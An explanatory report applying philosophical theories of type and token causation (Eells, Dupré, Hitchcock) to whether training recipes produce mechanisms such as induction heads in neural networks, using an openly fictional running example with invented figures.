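# Singular and general causal claims about how training recipes produce mechanisms in neural networks

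## What is the difference between the two claims?

Neural networks get their internal workings from training, an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the weights) which nobody sets by hand. Researchers who take a trained network apart sometimes find a recognisable piece of machinery inside it and want to know how it got there. Two answers sound much alike:

- This recipe tends to produce M.
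- This recipe produced M in this network.

M is the mechanism, and the recipe is how someone set up the training. A *general claim* is a sentence of the form "the recipe tends to produce M". It is about a kind of training run, including runs that nobody has carried out. A *singular claim* is a sentence of the form "the recipe produced M", and it is about one run that took place and the network that came out of it.

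### Recipes, seeds and runs

A *recipe* is everything the experimenters choose before training except the seed: the data, the architecture (the network's layout), the objective (the quantity training raises or lowers), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the schedule. The *seed* is a number that fixes the pseudo-random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A *run* is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one network. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some step of a run.

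*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system entered in a research competition, clearly separates the recipe from the seed. A new seed changed the starting values of the trainable weights, the order of the data and the dropout (a random switching-off of units during training), but never which items the system trained on. The separation is partly a matter of choice, though, because if someone had deliberately sorted the items from easy to hard, the order would have been part of the recipe.

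The seed matters more in some recipes than in others. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared controllers for a robot arm. Four versions of one controller, SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. For another controller, ACT, the differences between the four seeds were no larger than chance could explain. Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, the models trained with two of the seeds got exactly the same score but differed on 17 test items.

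### The running example

The following example, including its numbers, is fictional. A lab trains small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. M is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text mentions "Marta Ruiz" and later has "Marta" again, the head raises the probability of "Ruiz".

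A *mechanism* here means a specified kind of internal computation that a network either has or lacks according to a specified test. The usual test for induction heads comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which feeds the network the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the network's score for that token (copying). Because the tokens are random, the network can't rely on phrases memorized in training.

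Such tests give a graded score, so the lab in the example sets a threshold beforehand. The result can also depend on which test is used. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained some networks on artificial data in which no token depended on the one before it. None of those networks formed an induction head by the prefix-matching score, but other measures detected partial induction-like behaviour in some of them.

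Under recipe R, many training texts contain a passage that appears twice. Recipe R0 replaces the second copy with fresh text of the same length and changes nothing else. The lab runs each recipe with 100 seeds. M forms in 70 runs under R and in 20 under R0.

The words "within the same text" are important in that description because another kind of repetition damages induction heads. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied networks trained many times on the same small set of data, alongside other data. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, some networks copied text only as well as networks with a third of their parameters, while their general performance fell by the equivalent of a 15% cut in size at most. Their prefix-matching scores also fell disproportionately. "Trained on repeated data" could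 therefore describe a recipe that builds M or one that damages it, and nobody can assess either claim until the recipe is more exact.

### Types and tokens

Philosophers have long distinguished *token causation*, also known as singular or actual causation, from *type causation*, or general causation. ("Token" here does not refer to tokens of text.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates token causation with "The drought caused the famine", which is about a particular drought and a particular famine, and type causation with "Drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about drowsy driving in general. In the chapter *Token-level probabilistic causation* (2009, first printed in 1991), the philosopher Ellery Eells describes token causation as a relation between two concrete events that actually occurred, and type causation as a relation between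 two properties or factors. He gave each level its own theory.

Philosophers dispute whether singular and general causal claims describe two kinds of causation or one kind at two levels. In *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, Hitchcock (1995) argues against Eells that there is only one kind, but he agrees that the claims commit a speaker to different things. "David's smoking caused him to develop lung cancer" can't be true unless David smoked and got lung cancer. "Eating one kilogram of uranium 235 causes death" is true although nobody has ever died that way.

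A general claim about a recipe can also be true before anyone has run the recipe. In the fictional lab, 30 runs under R ended without an induction head. The singular claim is false for each of those 30 networks, since there is no M for the recipe to have produced, but this doesn't undermine the general claim. It is harder to judge the singular claim for the 70 networks that do have the head. M also forms in 20 of 100 runs without any repeated passages, so some of the 70 might have formed it anyway.

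Machine learning has its own version of the distinction. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) complained that most published findings about BERT, a widely used language model of the time, rested on a handful of released networks. Such a finding holds for the "artifact", the particular network tested, but may not hold for the "procedure" (architecture, data, initialisation scheme and objective). To help check this, they trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Their terms match the philosophers' closely but not exactly, because a statement about an artifact may only describe it, whereas a singular claim is about what caused one of its features.

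A more recent example concerns data attribution, the attempt to identify the training examples responsible for some behaviour of a network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that some methods treat the task as reshuffling the data and retraining, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example contributed to that specific network. These are different questions, and Biderman and colleagues report that published work commonly confuses them.

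There is one more piece of vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "causation" for relations between things like droughts and crashes, and uses "influence" for relations between variables, as in "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows". Crossing this with the type/token distinction gives four sorts of claim:

| | One run (token) | A kind of run (type) |
|---|---|---|
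| Causation | The repeated passages caused the induction head in this network. | Training on repeated passages causes induction heads. |
| Influence | How often passages repeated in this run affected how strong its induction head became. | How often passages repeat affects how strong induction heads become. |

A good deal of quantitative work on training belongs in the bottom right cell. Aoyama and colleagues, for instance, fitted a formula for the number of weight updates U after which induction heads appear:

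$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the number of texts per update, C is the length of each text in tokens, and T is a constant. By this formula, doubling the length of the texts cuts the number of updates by about 35%. That is useful to know, and it describes how one quantity varies with others across a whole range of recipes. It doesn't pick out any event as the cause of any particular head.

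### Rather than what?

An influence claim can describe a whole curve, while a causal claim usually compares two points on it and is ambiguous until somebody says which two. In Hitchcock's example, f(x) is the probability of lung cancer for someone who smokes x packs a day. Smoking one pack a day causes lung cancer in the sense that f(1) > f(0). But in a country where nearly everybody smokes two packs a day, a doctor could just as well say that smoking one pack helps prevent lung cancer, because f(1) < f(2).

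For a training recipe, the other point on the curve is a *contrast recipe*, the alternative with which somebody compares the first. R0 plays that part in the running example. A set of real networks shows how much hangs on it. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small transformers while controlling two properties of the data: frequency, the share of tokens that repeat a token from earlier in the text, and reliability, the probability that the same continuation follows the repeated token. With frequency at 0.1, an induction head formed at a reliability of 0.5, and also at 0.9, but not at 0.1. Did a reliability of 0.5 make the difference? Compared with 0.1 it did, and compared with 0.9 it didn't. (Each combination in this grid is a single network, so "formed" means formed once. The pattern is regular enough across neighbouring combinations that luck with seeds probably doesn't explain it, though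 near the boundary one would want more runs.)

R0 has to be a complete recipe, because "without R" is too loose a contrast. *Causation and contrast classes*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, defends the view that causal claims compare an event with a class of alternatives, and that they are well defined only if all of the alternatives, or none, bear the right relation to the alternative outcomes. "Training without repeated passages" covers very different alternatives. The lab could replace the second copies with fresh text, or it could cut the texts so short that almost nothing can recur within them. Cutting them that short could itself prevent induction heads from forming. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues on natural text, networks that saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time formed none.

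The effect needs a contrast too. Weber and De Bal quote the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's version, in which a cause rather than its alternatives brings about an effect rather than *its* alternatives. In the running example, the effect is M rather than no M by the end of training, but it could instead have been M early rather than late. A cause of one need not be a cause of the other. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of training texts containing a repeated pair of tokens, the resulting heads were stronger, but they didn't emerge significantly earlier or later.

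### Where the probabilities come from

The figures of 70 and 20 in 100 suggest probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, but it isn't obvious what is random. Once the lab has fixed the recipe and the seed, training is almost deterministic. Slight differences can remain because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one execution to the next, which changes the rounding errors.

Throughout this report, probabilities range over seeds. M(R, s) is 1 if the run of recipe R with seed s ends with an induction head, and 0 if it doesn't. P(M | R) is the average of M(R, s) over all the seeds the lab might have drawn. This approach is standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal models in which a few outside variables determine all the rest, so a probability distribution over the outside variables yields one over everything else. Here the seed is the outside variable.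 Sellam and colleagues likewise summarise a procedure by its average result over seeds.

In this notation, the general claim compares two averages over seeds, P(M | R) = 0.7 and P(M | R0) = 0.2. The singular claim concerns the difference for one particular seed, M(R, s) − M(R0, s). This difference can only be 1, 0 or −1, so no seed has the average value of 0.5. *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between an average effect over a population and the effect on one unit with its background circumstances held fixed.

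The seed therefore plays a different role in the two claims. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds implicitly treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. That is right for a general claim, but in a singular claim the seed is part of the case, much as David's constitution is part of the explanation of his cancer.

### What M does is a separate question

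The general and singular claims are easy to confuse with a third causal claim, that M explains how the finished network behaves. M is the cause in the third claim and the effect in the other two.

Most of the well-known evidence about induction heads concerns what they do. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and knocked out attention heads more than 50,000 times in their analysis. In small models, knocking out the induction heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in a network's predictions further into a text. They consider this strong causal evidence for small networks made only of attention layers, but claim only correlational support for large models. Even the strongest of this evidence doesn't show why the heads formed. A head that formed because of repeated passages and a head that would have formed without them could do the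 same job in the finished network, and removing either would do the same harm.

Biderman and colleagues write that most research that reverse-engineers networks answers "what computations does this model perform?" rather than "why did these computations develop?" *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives much the same assessment. One exception is in the same paper as the knockouts. Olsson and colleagues also changed the transformer architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, and the jump in in-context learning shifted along with them. They used the result to argue about what the heads do, but architecture is part of the recipe, so the experiment is also evidence about how changing the recipe affects M.

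## When does a recipe tend to produce a mechanism?

"Training on repeated passages tends to produce induction heads" can mean at least three different things:

- Most runs of R end with M, so P(M | R) is above one half.
- R makes M more probable than R0 does: P(M | R) > P(M | R0).
- R makes M more probable than R0 does in every background context K: P(M | R, K) > P(M | R0, K) for every K. A *background context* is a combination of other factors, such as the width of the network or the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights).

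In the fictional lab's example, M forms in 70% of runs under R and 20% under R0, so it is both common under R and more probable than under R0. Either can be true without the other. If M forms in 95% of runs under both recipes, anyone who trains with R can expect an induction head, but the repeated passages don't make one more likely. If M forms in 8% of runs under R and 1% under R0, the repeated passages make M eight times as probable, but it still doesn't form in 92% of runs under R.

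Probabilistic theories of causation compare how likely an effect is with and without its supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of salt that a sorcerer has hexed. The salt always dissolves in water, but the hex makes no difference, because ordinary salt dissolves too. Smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never develop it, because it makes the disease more likely. Everyday use of "tends to" is looser and doesn't always imply a comparison. Predicting whether the next network trained with R will contain M requires only P(M | R), but choosing between R and R0 also requires P(M | R0).

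### Eells' theory of general causation

Eells requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context. The first five chapters of his *Probabilistic Causality* (1991) cover type-level causation, and Hitchcock's *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993) states the theory compactly.

Eells treats "C causes E" as shorthand for a relation among C, E, a population, and a type of population. Hitchcock suggests thinking of the type as a chancy set-up that produces populations. The probability of a factor is then how often it would appear in the long run if the set-up kept producing populations. For the fictional lab, a population is a batch of training runs. Its type is the set-up that generates such batches: which settings the lab allows, how often it uses each, and how it draws the seeds.

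The theory then divides the population into contexts. Each context fixes, as present or absent, every factor that affects the probability of E independently of C. If C is smoking and E is lung cancer, these factors might include exposure to asbestos and a genetic predisposition. Within each context, Eells compares the probability of E with C and without C, and there are four possible verdicts:

- C is a *positive cause* of E if it raises the probability of E in every context.
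- C is a *negative cause* if it lowers the probability in every context.
- C is *neutral* if it leaves the probability unchanged in every context.
- C is a *mixed cause* in all other cases.

*Contextual unanimity* is the requirement that a positive cause raise the probability in every context, without exception.

When a claim about training ranges over contexts, R and R0 stand only for the choice under study (repeated passages or fresh text), and K stands for the remaining choices, such as the learning rate. Strictly speaking, the learning rate is also part of the recipe, so R at a low learning rate and R at a high one are two recipes.

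Suppose the lab repeats its comparison at two learning rates, with 100 seeds for each recipe at each rate. Here are two invented sets of results, both of which give the two rates equal weight:

| Learning rate | Unanimous case: R | Unanimous case: R0 | Mixed case: R | Mixed case: R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| High | 45% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 20% | 60% | 25% |

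In the unanimous case, R is a positive cause of M relative to a population with these two contexts. R raises the average probability of M from 20% to 70%, but this gain of 50 percentage points describes neither learning rate well, because the gain is 85 points at the low rate and 15 at the high one. In the mixed case, R raises the probability of M by 35 points on average, although it lowers it at the high learning rate.

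### Holding the context fixed

The lab used each learning rate equally often with both recipes. Comparisons between recipes become unreliable when a context is more common with one recipe than with the other.

Suppose somebody doesn't train any networks but collects 200 that other people have trained, half with R and half with R0. The people who used R mostly had small budgets and trained for a short time, while the people who used R0 mostly trained for a long time. These are the (invented) numbers of networks with an induction head:

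| Training length | R | R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 of 80 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Long | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All networks | 42 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Going by the totals, repeated passages seem to hinder induction heads. But R is 20 points ahead among the networks with short training, and 20 points ahead among those with long training. The totals mislead because each one is an average with its own weights:

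$$P(M \mid R) = \sum_K P(M \mid R, K)\,P(K \mid R)$$

The weight P(K | R) is the share of R's runs that fall in context K. Short training has weight 0.8 in R's total but 0.2 in R0's, so comparing the totals mixes the effect of the passages with the effect of training length.

Reversals like this are instances of Simpson's paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, smokers mostly live in the country, and city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers could then have less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. The same imbalance can also make a recipe appear to have an effect when it has none. If M formed in 10% of short runs and 70% of long runs whatever the recipe, a collection in which R had most of the long runs could show 58 heads with R and 22 without it.

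A lab that does its own training can prevent this by running both recipes equally often in each context, or by assigning recipes to settings at random. But it shouldn't hold everything else fixed. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. Among people with the same amount of tar, smokers would be no more likely to get lung cancer than nonsmokers, even though smoking causes it. Likewise, suppose repeated passages promote induction heads only by helping to form a simpler attention head that induction heads rely on. A comparison restricted to networks with the simpler head would show no effect of R. Eells therefore holds fixed the factors that matter to E, except those that C itself influences.

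So we can't work out the contexts from probabilities alone, because we have to already know what R influences. The theory constrains how causation and probability are related, without reducing causation to probability.

### Averages and exceptions

John Dupré thinks contextual unanimity is far too strict a requirement. In *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells* (1990), he describes a population in which smoking makes lung cancer twelve times as likely on average but protects a small minority because of their constitution. Under the unanimity requirement, "smoking causes lung cancer" is false of the population as a whole. Even if the sentence were true, nobody would have good reason to believe it, because nobody could ever rule out that such a minority exists.

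Dupré's alternative is to ask whether C raises the probability of E in a *fair sample*, one that has the relevant factors in the same proportions as the whole population. For recipes, the condition is

$$\sum_K P(M \mid R, K)\,P(K) > \sum_K P(M \mid R_0, K)\,P(K)$$

Both sides of the condition use the same weights P(K), so the mistake with the collected networks can't occur. In the mixed case above, with each learning rate weighted at one half, the two sides are 60% and 25%, so the condition holds and R causes M in Dupré's sense.

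He makes two further arguments, both about evidence. First, a controlled experiment is the clearest case of good evidence for a probabilistic cause, and it measures an average effect. If causes had to be unanimous, we could learn hardly anything from such an experiment about what causes what. Second, there are too many contexts to check. With 31 relevant factors, each present or absent, there are about two billion combinations. That is the same order of magnitude as the human population, so the average context would contain about one person. Training runs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 contexts, and 100 seeds for each of two recipes in each context would take 204,800 runs.

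Eells (1987), in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré*, defended the requirement. As Dupré reports the defence, a causal claim is always relative to a population, so we can say that smoking causes cancer among people without the unusual constitution, prevents it among people with it, and has a mixed effect in the population as a whole. Eells also objected to averaging as such, calling average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". If smoking protected people who exercise from heart attacks and endangered people who don't, whether it "caused" heart attacks on average would depend on how many people exercise.

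The mixed case shows what he was worried about. If h is the share of runs at the high learning rate, the average effect of R in percentage points is

$$80(1-h) - 10h = 80 - 90h$$

This is positive until h reaches 8/9 and negative after that. If high learning rates became common enough, R would go from promoting induction heads to hindering them, without any change in what happens at either rate. Dupré accepts such consequences because our biochemistry affects what smoking does to us, and he sees no reason why our habits shouldn't too. He thinks that discovering a subpopulation with a reversed effect supplements the claim about the whole population rather than refuting it.

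Eells and Dupré disagree mostly about how to use the word "cause", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*. It points out that Eells himself defined the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality as a measure of "average degree of causal significance". In the mixed case, both philosophers would accept every number in the table.

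For training recipes, though, the average is a weaker summary than it is for smoking. A health official deals with a population in which a definite share of people exercise, but training runs have no such natural population, because people pick the learning rate. The lab chose the equal weights in the example, and an engineer who plans to use the high rate would be wrong to adopt R on the basis of the 35-point average gain. But Dupré is right that nobody can check every context, so a sensible claim of unanimity covers a stated list of contexts.

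Even on a stated list, the strict requirement can give odd results. If the list includes texts too short for any induction head to form, R and R0 will tie at 0% there, and R will count as a mixed cause even though it never lowers the probability. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker condition that avoids this by requiring a cause to raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. The strict requirement also ignores differences in strength, and Dupré finds it arbitrary to distinguish so sharply between factors that reverse an effect and factors that only weaken it. R remains a positive cause if its effect falls from 85 points to 15, but not if it falls from 80 to −10.

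General claims about recipes average over seeds, and their contexts contain only what somebody could write into a recipe. Dupré sees no reason to believe in a finest level of description for causal laws, but neural networks very nearly have one, since training is almost deterministic once the lab has fixed the recipe and the seed. Including the seed in the context would ruin the general claim, however, because every probability would then be 0 or 1, and R could raise the probability of M in every context only if all seeds gave M under R and none did under R0.

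That leaves some variation inside each context. Philosophers call a class of cases *objectively homogeneous* if no further factor would split it into parts with different probabilities, and Twardy and Korb argue that contextual unanimity can't substitute for objective homogeneity. For example, R can raise the probability of M at every learning rate on the list but still, with some seeds, prevent a head that would have formed under R0.

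### How much repetition, and compared with what?

Eells compares a cause with its absence, whereas the condition at the start of this section compares R with a named alternative. Hitchcock's example shows why the alternative is needed. Patients receive a placebo, a moderate dose or a strong dose of a drug, and recover with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. If equal numbers of patients get the placebo and the strong dose, the probability of recovery without a moderate dose is 0.55, the average of 0.2 and 0.9. So the moderate dose, at 0.4, seems to prevent recovery. It would count as a cause only if there were more than five placebos for every two strong doses, but that ratio has nothing to do with whether the drug works.

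"No moderate dose", like "without R", covers very different alternatives. The moderate dose promotes recovery compared with the placebo but not compared with the strong dose.

Naming the contrast doesn't help if the cause groups together treatments with opposite effects. Hitchcock also considers recovery without side effects, which has a probability of 0.2 with the placebo, 0.3 with the moderate dose and 0.1 with the strong one. Whether "taking the drug" promotes this outcome depends on how many patients take each dose, and Hitchcock thinks it's a virtue of his theory that it gives no answer. "Training on repeated data" has the same problem, because it covers both recipes that build induction heads and recipes that damage them.

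His own proposal is to treat the whole curve as the basic causal fact. For a recipe, let x be the share of training texts that contain a repeated passage. Each context then has its own function

$$f_K(x) = P(M \mid x, K)$$

and sentences such as "R promotes M" give partial information about these functions. Positive and negative causes are, on this view, a convenient vocabulary for describing curves, with no deeper division behind it. Hitchcock's argument from decisions seems persuasive here. A doctor who knows the probability of recovery at every dose, along with the costs and side effects, has what she needs to write the prescription, and it wouldn't help her to learn in addition which doses deserve the title of "cause". An engineer who knew f_K for her own learning rate and architecture would be in the same position.

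Almost nobody has the whole curve, and the points that a comparison of R with R0 leaves out could be higher or lower.

### Routes that pull in opposite directions

A recipe may affect M in more than one way at once. In the standard example, from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a powerful risk factor for thrombosis. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the protective effect is stronger for many women, so the pills lower their risk overall. Yet the pills raise the risk both among women who become pregnant and among women who don't.

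Hitchcock distinguishes the *net effect*, which combines all the routes, from *component* or path-specific effects, which each run along one route. Holding pregnancy fixed isolates the direct route. Eells doesn't hold fixed anything that the cause influences, so his theory is about net effects. A net effect of zero doesn't rule out component effects. In the version of the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation, the two routes cancel exactly, so the pills have no net effect on thrombosis even though they promote it along one path.

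Something similar could happen in training. Suppose the lab's software stops a run once the network's prediction error falls to a set target. Repeated passages are easy to predict, so runs under R reach the target sooner. R then affects M in two opposing ways. The passages reward copying, which promotes the induction head, but they also shorten training, which leaves less time for a head to form.

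Suppose the numbers are the same as for the collected networks. Under R, 80 of 100 runs are short, and 42 end with M. Under R0, 20 of 100 runs are short, and 58 end with M. If the lab overrides the stopping rule and makes all runs short, M forms in 30% of runs under R and 10% under R0. If it makes all runs long, M forms in 90% under R and 70% under R0.

These figures are the same as before, but they support a different conclusion. In the collected networks, training length depended on people's budgets, and the difference between 42 and 58 was not an effect of R. Under the stopping rule, training length depends on R, so a lab that switches from R0 to R and keeps the rule will get fewer induction heads. R's net effect is −16 points, while its component effect, with training length held fixed, is +20 points. The table doesn't show why the runs were short, and one has to know that to tell the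 two situations apart.

It also matters that the lab sets the length of training instead of sorting its finished runs into short and long. A run under R0 that stops early is unusual, and whatever made it unusual (perhaps a lucky set of initial weights) might also affect whether the head forms. In that case, sorting the runs would compare unlike seeds.

Both effects are equally real. The net effect matters to someone who must keep the stopping rule, and the component effect matters to someone who can remove the rule or wants to know what the passages do to the network.

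### The form of a complete general claim

Here is the claim about the fictional lab written out in full, for the unanimous case:

In these small transformers, repeating a passage within many of the training texts, rather than replacing the second copy with fresh text of the same length, raises the share of runs that end with an induction head from 20% to 70%. Half the runs use the low learning rate, where the gain is 85 percentage points, and half use the high one, where it is 15.

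This gives the recipe, the contrast recipe, the population of runs, the contexts and the size of the effect. If training length can vary with the recipe, the claim should also specify whether the lab held that length fixed. The number of seeds needed to support such percentages is a separate, statistical question.

Most published claims will be shorter, and some omissions matter more than others. A claim that omits the contrast is not definite enough to test, and one that omits the population gives an average with unknown weights. A claim that omits the separate contexts can still be true of the average, but it would describe the unanimous case and the mixed case in the same words, "R makes M much more probable". In the mixed case, that would mislead anyone who trains at the high learning rate.

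## Can the changing probability of a mechanism show what caused it?

Suppose a run starts on fresh text only, and at step 1,000 an engineer decides on the spot to add the repeated passages. The run ends at step 10,000 with an induction head. To find out whether the passages produced the head in this network, Eells would track the probability of the head from just before the engineer added them until the end of the run.

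Ellery Eells's theory of singular causation is based on how the probability of an effect changes over time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time*. It differs from his general theory in two ways. First, only the context of the actual case matters, so what the training passages would have done at another learning rate is irrelevant. Second, he compares the probability of the effect before and after the cause, and keeps following it from there, instead of comparing its probability with and without the cause.

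The changing value is called a *probability trajectory*. For a training run, it is the probability that the run will end with M, followed from step to step. Peressini (2017), in *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind*, gives the formal definition, which in the present notation is

$$P_M(t) = P(M \mid K \,\&\, W_t)$$

K contains the other causes of M in this particular case, plus anything that alters how the candidate cause works, and it is the same at every step. W_t contains the further relevant events that have happened by step t.

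### The four verdicts

Let c be the event under examination (here, the arrival of the passages), and suppose that c and M both occurred. Eells distinguishes four cases:

- M occurred *because of* c if the probability of M is higher just after c than just before, and stays higher until M occurs.
- M occurred *despite* c if the probability is lower just after c than just before, and rises only gradually from then on.
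- M occurred *independently of* c if the probability is the same just after c as just before, and rises only gradually from then on.
- M occurred *autonomously of* c if the probability is higher just after c than just before, but at some point before M occurs it falls back to its earlier value or below.

Peressini's statement of the first verdict also requires the probability to be high after c, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 might not be enough.

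Here are four invented runs, one for each verdict. In each, the engineer introduces the passages at step 1,000, and the probability changes smoothly between the later points.

| | Just before | Just after | Step 5,000 | Step 10,000 | M occurred ... the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1 | because of |
| Run 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | despite |
| Run 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | independently of |
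| Run 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1 | autonomously of |

In run 1, the passages raised the probability of an induction head, and that probability never fell back. In run 2, the engineer picked a handful of passages that recurred thousands of times across the data. Such repetition damages induction heads, but one formed anyway. In run 3, the texts already contained so many recurring names and phrases that the new passages made no difference. In run 4, one attention head began to turn into an induction head after the passages appeared, but then lost that ability. Much later, a head in another layer became an induction head.

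Eells also measured how far each verdict applies. Write P⁻ and P⁺ for the probabilities just before and just after c, and L for the lowest value between c and the outcome. As Peressini reports them, the degrees are:

$$\text{because} = L - P^-, \qquad \text{despite} = P^- - P^+$$
$$\text{independently} = 1 - |P^- - P^+|, \qquad \text{autonomously} = P^+ - L$$

Run 1 has L = 0.55, so M occurred because of the passages to degree 0.35. If the probability had dipped to 0.30 on the way, the degree would have been only 0.10.

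Some philosophers deny that singular causation comes in degrees, partly because rival measures rank causes differently. Run 1 and a run in which the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and stays there show how that can happen. Both get a degree of 0.35, but the passages nearly tripled the probability of M in run 1, while in the other run they cut the probability of *not* getting M to an eighth of what it was. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure can be useful without being the only correct one. Scientists often have far more contributing causes than they can act on, so they need a way to pick out the important ones.

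### Estimating a trajectory

A single run ends with M or without it, so it gives no probabilities. To get them, the lab can use *branched runs*, which continue from a saved checkpoint of another run with new random choices or a changed recipe. For example, the lab saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, along with the optimiser's internal state, and starts 50 branches from it, each with a new order for the remaining data. It trains them all to step 10,000 and counts how many have an induction head.

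For the value just before the switch, the branches continue on fresh text, because nobody had yet planned anything else. For the value just after, they start from the same weights but train on the repeated passages. The jump from 0.20 to 0.55 in run 1 therefore reflects a change in the upcoming data, since the passages haven't yet had time to alter the network. An event such as a single corrupted batch is different, because its effect is already in the weights one step later.

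The standard error of a share p estimated from n branches is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 branches, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 0.06 when p is 0.20 and 0.07 when p is 0.55. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.09, so a jump of 0.35 is easy to detect. A jump from 0.35 to 0.40 would be too small to detect reliably, and the lab would need about 750 branches on each side just to make the standard error half as large as the jump.

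Showing that the probability *stayed* higher is harder. The lab can estimate it at only a few checkpoints, and a dip between two of them could change the correct description from "because of" to "autonomously of". Adding checkpoints makes the lab more likely to find dips that aren't there, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low.

It also takes a lot of compute. Each set of 50 branches from step 1,000 takes as much compute as 45 full runs, and a set from step 5,000 takes as much as 25. The three estimates for run 1 therefore take as much compute as 115 full runs, and they cover only one network.

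Another question is how soon before c "just before" has to be. Peressini argues that Eells' theory fails on this point when time is continuous. The theory requires the probability to jump at every cause and to stay constant for a moment on either side. But whatever leads up to a cause in the last instants before it is also a cause of the effect, so the probability would have to jump during those instants too. Training avoids this mathematical difficulty because it proceeds in steps, so "just before" can mean one step earlier.

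A practical version of the difficulty remains because labs save checkpoints only at intervals. If the last checkpoint before the passages was saved at step 500, and the probability had already climbed from 0.20 to 0.50 by step 999, a lab using that checkpoint for the comparison would wrongly attribute that rise to the passages.

### Scheduled changes

Engineers usually script changes of data before the run. Suppose the script switches the data at step 1,000. Branches started at step 999 follow the same script and get the repeated passages one step later, so 55% of them end with M. The probability of M is therefore 0.55 both before and after the switch. Eells' verdict changes to "independently of", although the passages do exactly what they did in run 1.

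This is a problem with the theory as well as with the branches. The early points of a trajectory take into account the events that led up to the cause, including the script. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn, 2011) explains a similar problem for theories that compare the effect's probability with and without the cause. If the history up to the time of the cause makes the cause certain, its absence has probability zero. The effect's probability without the cause is then undefined, because the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

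One way round this is to average over what the script might have done. Suppose that at step 1,000 the script makes a random draw and brings in the passages with probability q. Before the draw, the probability of M is

$$0.20(1-q) + 0.55q = 0.20 + 0.35q$$

If the passages come in, the probability rises to 0.55, a gain of 0.35(1 − q). When q is 0.5, the gain is 0.175. When q is 0.9, the gain is 0.035, which is too small to detect with 50 branches. So the more likely the switch was, the less of a cause it appears to be, regardless of what the passages do to the network.

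A better way is to start two sets of branches from the same checkpoint, one with the passages and one with fresh text. The probability of the mechanism is 0.55 in the first set and 0.20 in the second, whatever the script was going to do. Glynn mentions a similar approach in philosophy by David Lewis and Peter Menzies, who ask what the probability of the effect would have been if the cause hadn't occurred. That question has an answer even when the cause was certain to occur, and in training the lab can find the answer by experiment.

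But the lab is then asking whether the passages raised the probability of M in the actual context, and no longer comparing the probability before and after them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this test as a first attempt at defining an actual cause. It fails because some causes lower the probability of their effects, and some events raise the probability of an outcome that they don't cause. The lab can still apply Eells' other requirement by checking that the probability stays above 0.20 until the end.

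Paired branches also help when two things change at once. If the engineer doubles the learning rate at the same step, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Eells holds the other causes fixed, so both sets of branches should use the new learning rate.

### Causes that were there from the start

In the original example, recipe R includes the repeated passages from the first training step onward, so no checkpoint predates the cause. The only earlier event is the lab's decision to use R, and the probability of M before that decision depends on how the lab chooses its projects.

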